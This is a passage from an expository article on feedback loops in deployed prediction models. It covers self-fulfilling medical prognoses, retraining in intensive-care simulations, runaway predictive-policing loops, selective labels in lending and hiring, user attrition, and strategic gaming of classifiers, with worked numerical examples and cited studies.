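The effect is milder if clinicians match the intensity of treatment to the score, so that a prediction of 50% cuts the risk by 50% and a prediction of 25% cuts it by 25%. The flagged patients' risk is then h(p) = 0.5(1 − p). With retraining, successive models predict 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31.25%, approaching 33.3%. At that limit the prediction is right, but 67 of the 200 patients fall ill, compared with 50 if the hospital had never updated the first model. Liley and colleagues also found that the limit of repeated retraining, if there is one, generally does not minimise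 the number of bad outcomes for a given treatment budget.

For example, a drug might raise the risk of emergency admission. A first model identifies this risk, and doctors take patients off the drug. An analyst then fits a second model to patients' prescriptions at the time of scoring and their admissions afterwards. Most patients who were on the drug at scoring had stopped taking it by the time admissions were counted, so the second model underestimates the drug's risk. If the second model replaces the first, doctors lose their reason to take patients off the drug.

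Naive updating can also hide improvements in a model. Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which each new model would be more accurate than the last for untreated patients, but the measured accuracy doesn't improve because interventions differ from one round to the next. A hospital that compares the measured figures may therefore keep the inferior model.

### When a bad forecast withholds treatment

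Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a machine to add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. It is scarce and often causes complications, so a hospital might decide not to offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from this patient and others like them, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model five years later, it predicts 0% survival for this group.

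In the sepsis example, retraining at least brought the treatment back every second round. Here a prediction of 0% rules out ECMO, and without ECMO nobody in the group survives, so the model is stable in the sense of the previous section. Even if better ECMO machines would now save 30% of these patients, the hospital's records would contain no cases showing it.

The underlying mistake is to treat a high risk of death as evidence that treatment will not help. Balcarcel and colleagues write that ECMO may benefit transplant recipients despite their poor odds, but may be futile for patients with end-stage heart failure who cannot receive a new heart. A model that predicts only survival can give both groups the same score.

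### Good discrimination can accompany harm

The ECMO model would pass a conventional accuracy check, since its predictions of death come true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if deployment makes outcomes worse for some group of patients.

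Their main example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it uses a model to predict survival and treats only those predicted to live for six months. The model relies on tumour growth, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would gain most from it.

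In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the first group still survive, but only 20 of the second do. The 20 additional deaths raise the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71.

The formal result covers a simple setting with a yes-or-no feature, treatment and outcome. It requires that:

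- the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one;
- under the model, it treats one of the two groups and not the other;
- the mix of patients stays the same.

Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes. A higher AUC means the gap between the groups has widened, and a lower AUC means it has narrowed. Someone who knows the old policy can therefore tell whether the group whose treatment changed is better or worse off.

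| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients expected to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row, and the sepsis model in the last. If the treatment helps both groups, whether AUC rises or falls depends only on the rule for giving it. AUC rises when patients expected to do well get the treatment and falls when high-risk patients do, whether or not the change of policy was good. This holds whatever the AUC was before deployment, even for models that performed well on historical data.

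van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments, which produced harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. These did not require extreme treatment effects, or large differences in how much the two groups benefited. The setting is still much simpler than most hospitals, where doctors already treat some patients and not others, and where models use many features. The paper leaves those cases open, and its table is meant for diagnosing a deployment after the fact, not for approving one.

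A second theorem concerns calibration, which means that among patients with a predicted risk of, say, 20%, the outcome occurs in 20%. If a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. The sepsis model predicted a 50% risk for patients whose risk was 25% once treated, and this prediction was wrong because the treatment it prompted worked. A stable model can be calibrated after deployment, as the coin model was, but then it was not calibrated on the historical data.

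### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Researchers have tested these mechanisms on real patient records by simulating the response to the model. The earliest study discussed here, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020), used 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. When a model predicted death for a patient who had survived (a false positive) and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the patient's outcome to death, as if the patient had received palliative care instead of treatment. When a model wrongly predicted survival, they left the outcome unchanged because they assumed the patient would die even with treatment.

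In one experiment, researchers trained a logistic regression model on 10% of the data, updated it in batches with another 70%, and tested it on the remaining 20%, whose outcomes they did not alter. The model began with a false positive rate of 20%, so it predicted death for one in five survivors. Over about 50 updates that rate kept climbing, while the AUC barely changed. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, and the updates raised the predicted risks without changing that ranking much. The researchers reset the cutoff after every update to bring the false positive rate back to 20%, but they had to set it using records in which earlier false positives now counted as correct predictions.

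The problem did sometimes show up in AUC. When Adam and colleagues updated random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) each year, the loop pushed their AUC below that of a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated. Without the loop, the updated models were much better than the old one. False positives rose fastest with a single update step on only the newest batch, and keeping the original training data slowed the rise. Refitting to the past year alone, which earlier work had recommended for handling a new hospital record system, was among the worst options.

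Full trust is a strong assumption. Among 1,000 patients with a death rate of 10%, a false positive rate of 20% means the model wrongly predicts 180 deaths. If all 180 of those patients died, the death rate would rise to 28% in the first round, and a hospital would surely notice. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and false positives rose more slowly when simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time. Lowering trust as the model made more errors on the original data helped with one type of model but not with random forests.

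In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated the helpful kind of loop, in which clinicians act on a prediction to try to prevent the outcome. They used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston and varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the intervention worked. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. After one round of retraining, a model that predicts death lost between 9% and 39% specificity.

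Using one model also made another perform worse. A mortality model lost 8% to 15% specificity when the researchers built it after a model for acute kidney injury had come into use, because the kidney model had already changed the records used to train the mortality model. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that checks each model only against its own effects would miss these interactions. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every scenario, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model.

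### Interest rates and house prices

A bank that charges higher interest to borrowers it considers riskier can cause some of the defaults it predicts, a loop that Fybish and Susnjak also describe. Suppose that 4% of a group of borrowers would default at a basic interest rate of 5%. The bank adds one percentage point of interest for each point of predicted risk, and each added point of interest raises the default rate by half a point. If the bank predicts that 4% will default, it charges 9% interest, and 6% default. As it retrains on each new set of results, its predictions rise to 6%, 7% and 7.5%, and approach 8%. If it had wrongly predicted 8% at the start, it would have charged 13% interest and exactly 8% would have defaulted, so its accounts would never have shown the error.

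In a riskier group, where 8% would default at the basic interest rate, the same process raises defaults to 16%. The interest rates double the gap between the groups from 4 to 8 percentage points, so whatever feature distinguishes them becomes a stronger predictor of default.

Approval can also have the opposite effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, point out that a loan may keep a struggling applicant solvent, while a refusal may help to bankrupt them. A lender usually cannot observe how refused applicants would have repaid. Both works use lending as an example without measuring the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl's experiments include real loan data, but they add the predictions' influence artificially.

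A price estimate can fulfil itself if buyers and sellers both treat it as the going rate. In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) simulated this with a standard dataset of Boston house prices. The model started with 30% of the houses. In each later sale, the buyer followed the model's estimate with probability p and otherwise paid the original price from the dataset. Buyers who followed the estimate paid a random price centred on it, with variance s times the model's mean squared error. Each sale replaced the oldest record, and in the main runs the model retrained after every 20 sales.

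Accuracy on held-out sales improved with each round, and R², the share of price variation the model accounts for, approached its maximum of 1. To see why, suppose that every buyer follows the model and s is 0.3. Once these sales have replaced all the old records, the squared error is roughly 30% of what it was, and after another full replacement it is roughly 9%. The model has not learned more about what houses are worth to buyers. Testing on held-out sales does not reveal this, because those sales come from the same market, where many prices already follow the estimate.

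When fewer than half of buyers followed the estimate, R² sometimes stayed well below 1 or even fell. Widely scattered prices could also keep R² from rising, and they affected a flexible tree-based model more than a linear one. The linear model started out less accurate but overtook the tree-based model after several rounds, so a developer comparing the two on live data would have changed their ranking for reasons unrelated to the original prices.

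### What hospitals have observed

The retraining loops in this section are all simulated or hypothetical, but field studies have observed parts of such loops. The best-supported part is the first step, where giving clinicians a score can change what happens to patients. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of the CONCERN early-warning system, in which the risk of death was 35.6% lower and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter with the system. Random assignment makes it unlikely that an unrelated change in care explains the difference.

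Most other evidence on this step is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, reports relative mortality reductions of 18.7% and 17% for two sepsis systems. The first figure comes from comparing patients whose care teams confirmed an alert within three hours with patients whose teams did not, but teams may respond faster when patients are more obviously ill or shifts are better staffed. The second comes from a before-and-after comparison that adjusted for patient mix, season and longer-term trends.

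An earlier review, *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows how such comparisons can mislead. Four of the five research groups that reported hospital mortality saw it fall after they introduced a model to predict deterioration, but only one of the decreases was statistically significant. In that study, the model ran for ten months before clinicians saw its alerts. Mortality then fell among patients both with and without alerts, so staff training or closer attention to deteriorating patients may account for some of the improvement.

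It is much harder to establish whether successful treatment then makes a deployed model look worse. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* (2023) found that most studies of sepsis models in use did not report how accurate the models were in practice. Of the three that did, two showed marked declines and one showed an improvement. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports that a model that predicts death after surgery had a modestly lower AUC in live use than in development. The patients also differed from those in the original data, so the decline could reflect a change in the population that the model did not cause. Neither result separates the effect of treatment from other causes.

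Existing warning systems may have affected the records before a new model arrives. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that standard evaluations can give paradoxical results when they ignore this influence. This is field evidence for the contamination that Vaid and colleagues simulated, but the study does not follow a model through retraining.

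The closest field evidence on forecasts of death concerns doctors' predictions rather than a model's. Most patients who die in hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest do so after doctors limit or withdraw life support, often because the doctors expect a poor recovery. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), 38 specialists reviewed 1,431 in-hospital deaths after resuscitation at one centre, including some from organ failure or a further arrest. For each case, three or four specialists estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one of them put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (63.8%), and all of them did in 227 (15.9%).

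These figures suggest that records of such deaths make some patients look more hopeless than they were, and a model trained on those records would make the same error. The figures do not show that two-thirds of the patients would have recovered. The typical estimate was below 1%, only 203 cases had even one estimate of 10% or more, and the specialists knew that the patients had died.

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, took a more direct approach by following 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose life support was not withdrawn in the first four weeks. After a year, 67.3% had died or were severely disabled. No patient with two or more unfavourable test results within 14 days had a good outcome, so the combined tests predicted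 poor recovery even without early withdrawal.

Single early signs were less reliable. Among patients who later recovered well and had their reflexes tested in the first week, 5 of 29 lacked both pupil and corneal reflexes. By the second week, only 1 of 33 did. If a hospital had withdrawn treatment solely because both reflexes were absent in the first week, some patients who would have recovered would have died, and its records would have made the sign look more reliable than it was. Goetze and colleagues also compared their patients with 39 others from whom doctors had withdrawn life support early. The test results of those 39 were at least as bad as those of the patients with poor outcomes. This makes a self-fulfilling prophecy less likely as the main explanation for the tests' accuracy, but it cannot show how any of the 39 would have fared with continued treatment.

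## When the model decides whose outcomes are recorded

When a hospital withdraws life support, it changes what happens to the patient and loses the chance to see what continued treatment would have done. A decision can also limit what we can observe without changing anyone's behaviour, by determining whose outcomes are recorded.

Selective labels are outcomes that an organisation observes only for the cases it chose to let through or examine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. A court may want to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial, but a defendant held in jail cannot miss it. The records cover only released defendants, so a model that influences who is released also influences the data for the next model.

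### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Suppose two districts, East and West, have equal crime. By chance, police records start with 12 incidents in East and 10 in West. Each week, the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents. The patrol finds 5 incidents a week wherever it goes. After ten weeks, the records show 62 incidents in East and 10 in West.

East's share of recorded crime has risen from 55% to 86%. District now predicts recorded crime well, and the patrol created almost all of that correlation. If West had started with the 12 incidents, it would have ended with the 62. The problem doesn't show up in live data, because each week the model predicts that the next recorded incidents will come from East, and they do. Retraining doesn't help either, because no new records arrive from West.

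If the patrol had alternated between the districts, the record would have been 37 to 35. The original record doesn't show how much the police searched. East's 50 new incidents were recorded over ten weeks of patrols. West had no patrols in that time, so its count of zero is no evidence about West.

### A patrol that follows its own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less rigid patrol, which visits each district with a probability equal to its share of the record. They represented the record as an urn of coloured balls, one colour per district. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and patrol the district of that colour. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of that colour.

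When crime rates are equal, each district's share of the balls settles at a level that depends on luck. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. Starting from 12 balls for East and 10 for the other district, East's final share averages 55% and is typically within about 10 percentage points of that. A longer initial record reduces the role of luck, but it also keeps the final split closer to the initial one, whether or not the initial one was accurate.

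Suppose crime rates differ slightly between two districts, so that a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to the first and 11% of its visits to the second. Sending patrols in proportion to the crime rates would give the second district 52.4% of visits. Ensign and colleagues proved that when patrols are sent in proportion to the crimes already recorded, the second district's share approaches 100%. If visits start out evenly split, the second district supplies 52.4% of newly recorded crimes. This raises its share of visits, which raises its share of the next recorded crimes, and so on.

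The theorem describes a limit, which is approached very slowly when crime rates are this similar. If both counts start equal and follow their average growth, the first district's count must grow to about 3.5 billion times its starting size before the second district receives 90% of visits. Larger differences in crime rates speed this up, and so does discarding old records. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Given the estimated drug use in two regions, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

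The proposed correction discounts incidents that the police found because the model sent them there. If the patrol visits East 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the incidents it finds in East and 10% of those it finds in West. Write x for East's share of visits, and λ with a subscript for the chance of finding a crime on a visit. New records then arrive at these rates:

East: x · λ_E · (1 − x)

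West: (1 − x) · λ_W · x

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), so the ratio of new records is λ_E to λ_W however the police divide their visits. Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding data by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With the correction, the simulated Oakland patrols settled near the right split.

The method works only if the patrol has some chance of visiting every district. In the example that ended at 62 to 10, the patrol always visits East, so the police would discard everything it found and the record would stay at 12 to 10.

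### Drug policing in Oakland

Ensign and colleagues took their Oakland data from Lum and Isaac (2016), whose article *To predict and serve?* compared police records with an independent estimate of drug use. Lum and Isaac made the estimate by applying a 2011 national health survey to a synthetic population, artificial residents who match the city's demographics area by area. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as places outside them.

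The researchers then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial forecasting product, on the city's drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm gives each place a baseline rate and raises it temporarily after each recorded incident, much as seismologists model aftershocks. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

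This first result shows a model reproducing a pattern already in its data. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to the records the algorithm used on later days. The gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted places and the rate elsewhere kept growing.

Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offer a comparison that police records cannot. About 65% of recorded incidents concerned possession rather than dealing, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors. The simulated loop depends on the 20% increase, which the researchers chose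 rather than measured, but not on the drug-use estimates.

### Reported and discovered crime

Drug possession favours this kind of loop because it seldom has a victim who calls the police. Records of other crimes come mostly from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites figures that around 80% of crime reports come from victims and witnesses and about 6% from police at the scene.

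The police receive reports from the public no matter where they patrol, and in the urn model these reports weaken the loop considerably. If reported and discovered incidents count equally and reports reflect crime accurately, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second district 53.6% of visits in the long run in the example with rates of 10% and 11%. That is close to the correct 52.4%, and far from the 100% the district receives without reports.

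Reports can be skewed too, since some communities call the police less often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. The simulated model predicted too few hotspots in districts with low reporting rates, regardless of how much crime occurred there. This error arises without feedback from patrols, so correcting for that feedback would not remove it.

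The main field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol in their spare time. The boxes marked where burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles were forecast. A random draw decided whether officers got the algorithm's boxes or a human analyst's, and they did not know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. Mohler had earlier helped to introduce the algorithm.

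They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when police used the algorithm, but so did much of the crime recorded there. Arrests per crime on those days were about the same as on other days in two divisions and lower in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than the analysts' maps did, but it is weak evidence about feedback. Semsar and colleagues object that the trial did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the algorithm. The daily draw also makes a slow feedback loop hard to detect, because incidents recorded on either kind of day can influence the later choices of both the algorithm and the analysts. Brantingham and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to forecasts based on arrests or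 on crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) measured what happened inside PredPol boxes in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used in its forecasts, which moved some of the boxes. The software kept computing the old boxes but didn't show them to officers, so Jabri could compare places that received patrols with similar places that would have received them under the old list.

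Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, and there was suggestive evidence that recorded traffic incidents rose. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. Traffic offences are recorded because an officer is there, so a forecast based on them could reinforce itself. When patrols deter burglaries, fewer are recorded, which weakens the forecast that sent the patrols there. The study also found that the boxes widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for traffic incidents and serious violent crime. It observed how patrols affected the records but did not follow the effect through repeated forecasts.

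Older methods can also produce loops. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping, which sends officers where recent crime was densest. Both methods concentrated police over time. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of eight scenarios and had the smallest racial gap in police allocation in five, but its bias grew faster. In some scenarios the extra police went to White neighbourhoods, so we cannot infer from the Oakland result which residents a loop will affect elsewhere.

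The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) examined more than 5.9 million PredPol predictions delivered to US police forces and found persistent differences in race and income between targeted and untargeted neighbourhoods. Differences in crime, crime reporting or past patrols could each produce this pattern, and telling them apart requires a measure of crime that does not come from the police.

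### Applicants who were refused

Employers, like lenders, see outcomes only for the people they accept, so retraining corrects predictions that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic and lead to refusals. Suppose a lender needs a repayment rate of at least 86% to break even. It predicts 95% for one group of applicants, of whom only 80% repay, and 80% for another group, of whom 92% would repay. The lender accepts the first group, loses money, and soon sees the mistake in its accounts. It refuses the whole second group, so it never gets the repayment data that would reveal the other mistake.

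Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of models allows, even if nobody reacts to the model. In their example, every applicant would repay. The feature x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. The model has a single parameter θ, which cannot be negative, and predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least 50%.

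With full data, the best choice is θ = 0, which accepts everyone. But if the lender starts with any positive θ, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its upper limit. If that limit is 3, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 5% chance of repaying. The model is artificially rigid, since it cannot give everyone a high score, but the records contain nothing that contradicts the 5% estimate.

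Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data and assuming the worst, within stated limits, about their missing outcomes. Each retrained model then stays within a bounded distance of the model that full data would give, and narrower limits tighten the bound. In lending simulations, the method came close to retraining with every outcome known, but a lender can set useful limits only if it knows something about the applicants it refused.

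Lenders more commonly guess the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested it in a simulation that repeatedly retrained a credit model on accepted applicants. Only 1.4% of the loans the model approved appeared to go bad when it was evaluated on accepted applicants, compared with about 21% on a representative sample of applicants. Their own version of reject inference recovered roughly a quarter of the performance the model had lost by training only on accepted applicants. They concluded that lenders would gain more from correcting how they evaluate models than from guessing outcomes for training.

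Guessing the missing outcomes can also do damage. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reports a finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that reject inference, which estimates outcomes for rejected applicants, can raise accuracy in a retraining cycle while recall (sensitivity) collapses.

The problem is harder if the person deciding had information that the model lacks. A loan officer may turn down an applicant with a good score because of a court judgment that isn't among the model's features. Accepted applicants with the same score are then a poor guide to whether the refused applicant would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that in such cases the data may determine only a range for a model's performance.

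### Accepting some applicants at random

A lender can learn whether applicants it normally refuses would repay by approving a few of them. Suppose each repaid loan earns $10 and each default loses $60, so the lender breaks even at a repayment rate of 86%. It approves 200 people chosen at random from the group it believes repays at 80%. The test loses $800 if that belief is right and earns $880 if the true rate is 92%. In the second case, the estimate is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to show that the group is worth lending to. If 2,000 such applicants apply each year, lending to them all would then earn $8,800 annually.

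Kozodoi and colleagues had data on 1,967 small loans that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random in Spain. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning at least three months of missed payments, compared with 39% among normally accepted applicants.

The lender historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If conditions were otherwise the same, the two figures imply that 73% to 84% of loans to refused applicants would have gone bad. The lender was right about most of the people it refused, but roughly one in five would have repaid. It could learn this only from the random loans, which were expensive to make.

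Lenders can reduce their losses from experimenting by limiting which applicants they experiment with. In *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose accepting some applicants below the usual cutoff but none below a second, lower one. As the data improve, the lender adjusts both the range of scores it experiments with and how often it accepts applicants in that range. They proved that this can correct a biased starting dataset under certain assumptions about how scores are distributed, but the lender learns nothing new about anyone below the lower cutoff.

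Yang and colleagues also suggest cheaper trials, such as a very small loan or an internship. These give less reliable information, because someone who repays a small loan may default on a large one. The researchers found in their analysis that relying on such trials corrects the data more slowly.

Random choices can do little harm when a single mistake is minor. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulator of debt collection, compared a policy that chose at random 8% of the time with the same policy without random choices. Randomness lowered the expected score by about 0.5%. The loss could be much larger in loan approval, because lending to someone who will default is a bigger mistake than contacting a debtor in the wrong way.

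The experiment can also harm the people in it. In the invented test of 200 loans, if the lender's pessimism was justified, 40 borrowers default and may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) cites conditions under which some linear models can learn without deliberate experiments, and lists the ethics of such experiments as an open problem.

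### People who leave

Outcomes can also go missing because people stop using a system that serves them badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this by setting the number of users from a group in the next round equal to the current number times the share who stay, plus new arrivals. A higher loss makes people less likely to stay.

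In one of their examples, one group of users wants the answer −1 and another wants 1. The model gives everyone the same answer θ, and minimising the average squared error makes θ the mean of what current users want. A user with loss L stays with probability e^(−L). When the groups are equal in size, θ is 0 and every user has a loss of 1, so 37% of each group stay.

This balance is unstable. If equal numbers keep arriving but one group leads 51% to 49%, θ moves slightly towards that group, its members stay longer, and its lead grows by about 10% in the next round. Eventually θ approaches 1. Newcomers from the other group then have a loss of 4, and fewer than 2% of them stay. Neither group's wishes have changed, but someone reading the records would increasingly conclude that nearly everyone wants the same thing.

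Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier with two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations gave one group a small advantage, and after 500 rounds the other had almost disappeared from the data. In the simulation by Pagan and colleagues, by contrast, the shrinking group was less interested from the start.

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, which leaves out users whose loss is below a threshold during training and gives extra weight to those with the highest losses. This protects any group above a chosen minimum size, even if the developer does not know who belongs to it. In the classifier simulation, accuracy for the smaller group stayed at about 80%.

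The researchers then tested the robust method on text autocompletion. Online workers retyped tweets written in either African-American English or Standard-American English, using systems trained on different mixtures of the two, and said whether they would keep using the system. When the researchers simulated repeated training from the 1,000 responses, the robust method raised retention for African-American English from 0.70 to 0.85 and slightly lowered it for Standard-American English. The researchers assigned workers a dialect and, after a short task, asked only what they intended to do, so the experiment did not observe real users leaving.

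Robust training cannot easily distinguish a neglected minority from noisy or malicious data, since both produce high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) showed that a group can still shrink under common fairness rules, and that a rule keeps the groups in balance only if it equalises whatever makes people stay or leave.

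## When people adapt to what is rewarded

People may behave differently once they know, or can guess, what a system rewards. A borrower might pay off a credit card just before applying for a loan, or a jobseeker might copy phrases from the advertisement into an application. These actions change a model's inputs, so its predictions can become less accurate even if the borrower's risk of default and the jobseeker's ability to do the job stay the same.

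*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury has a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant knows something about the rule and can change their own features before Jury applies it, but every change takes resources. Contestant wants to be accepted using as few resources as possible, while Jury wants to judge Contestant correctly by their original features.

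### How far a feature moves

Perdomo and colleagues showed that this game is a special case of performative prediction, and they used a version of it in their lending simulation. With a single feature x, the model gives each applicant a score of θx. A higher score means a higher predicted risk of default, so applicants want a low one. An applicant who changes the feature from x to x′ pays a cost that grows with the square of the change. The applicant therefore chooses the x′ that maximises

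−θx′ − (x′ − x)²/(2ε).

The slope of this expression is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε, and setting it to zero gives

x′ = x − εθ.

Applicants move the feature in the direction the model rewards. They move it further if the model gives it more weight (a larger θ) or if it is easier to change (a larger ε). This ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map.

If ε is the same for everyone, all applicants move by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and the lender can correct for the shift by adding a constant. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, note that people may still spend a lot on changes that do not affect how well the model predicts.

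The feature becomes less informative when some people can change it more cheaply than others. Suppose that x has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with default, and that θ = 1. Half of the applicants cannot change the feature at all (ε = 0), and the other half can lower it by two units (ε = 2). The average reading falls by one unit, as it would if everyone had ε = 1. But a low reading can now come from either a safe borrower or one who found it easy to change. If ε is unrelated to both x and default, the correlation falls to

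0.5/√(1 + θ²Var(ε)) = 0.5/√2 = 0.35.

Since θ appears in the denominator, the more a model relies on a feature, the more it weakens that feature. The result also depends on who can easily make the change. In the last two rows of this table, ε has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with default.

| Who can change the feature | Correlation between feature and default |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 |
| Everyone, equally | 0.50 |
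| Half of applicants, unrelated to risk | 0.35 |
| Half of applicants, riskier than average | 0 |
| Half of applicants, safer than average | 0.71 |

In the last row, adaptation makes the feature more useful, because borrowers who change it are more likely to be safe. Björkegren and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation.

### Raising the bar

A lender can sometimes correct for gaming by raising its cutoff. Suppose it wants to accept everyone who would score at least 60 without gaming. A loan is worth $40 to an applicant and each additional point costs $5, so nobody will pay for more than 8 points. If the lender sets the cutoff at 68, everyone who starts at 60 or above can reach it for $40 or less and nobody who starts lower will try, so the lender accepts exactly the applicants it wanted.

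Some qualified applicants pay for this accuracy. Someone who starts at 62 meets the lender's original standard but must now spend $30 to get the loan. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear for a correct decision, and criticises earlier work for maximising accuracy without counting this burden.

No single cutoff is right for everyone if raising a score costs some applicants more than others. Suppose a second group of applicants pays $20 per point and so can afford only 2 points. With the cutoff at 68, the lender rejects those in this group who start between 60 and 66, although they are qualified. If it lowers the cutoff to 62 to include them, it also accepts members of the first group who started as low as 54. The lender cannot tell whether an applicant with a final score of 68 started at 60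 or at 66.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms with close to the lowest possible error for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change splits into one part that depends on the starting features and another that depends on the final ones. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) points out that this result does not extend to groups with different costs. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. Data can also be an obstacle. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) proves that a type of rule that an algorithm can learn from examples when nobody reacts to it may become unlearnable when people do, even if the costs are very simple.

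### Gaming and improvement

All of these examples involve gaming, in which people change the feature but not the outcome. When people improve, they change both. A student who memorises leaked answers is gaming a test, while one who learns the subject is improving. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies features that people can improve by preparing for a test, taking a certification course or gaining work experience.

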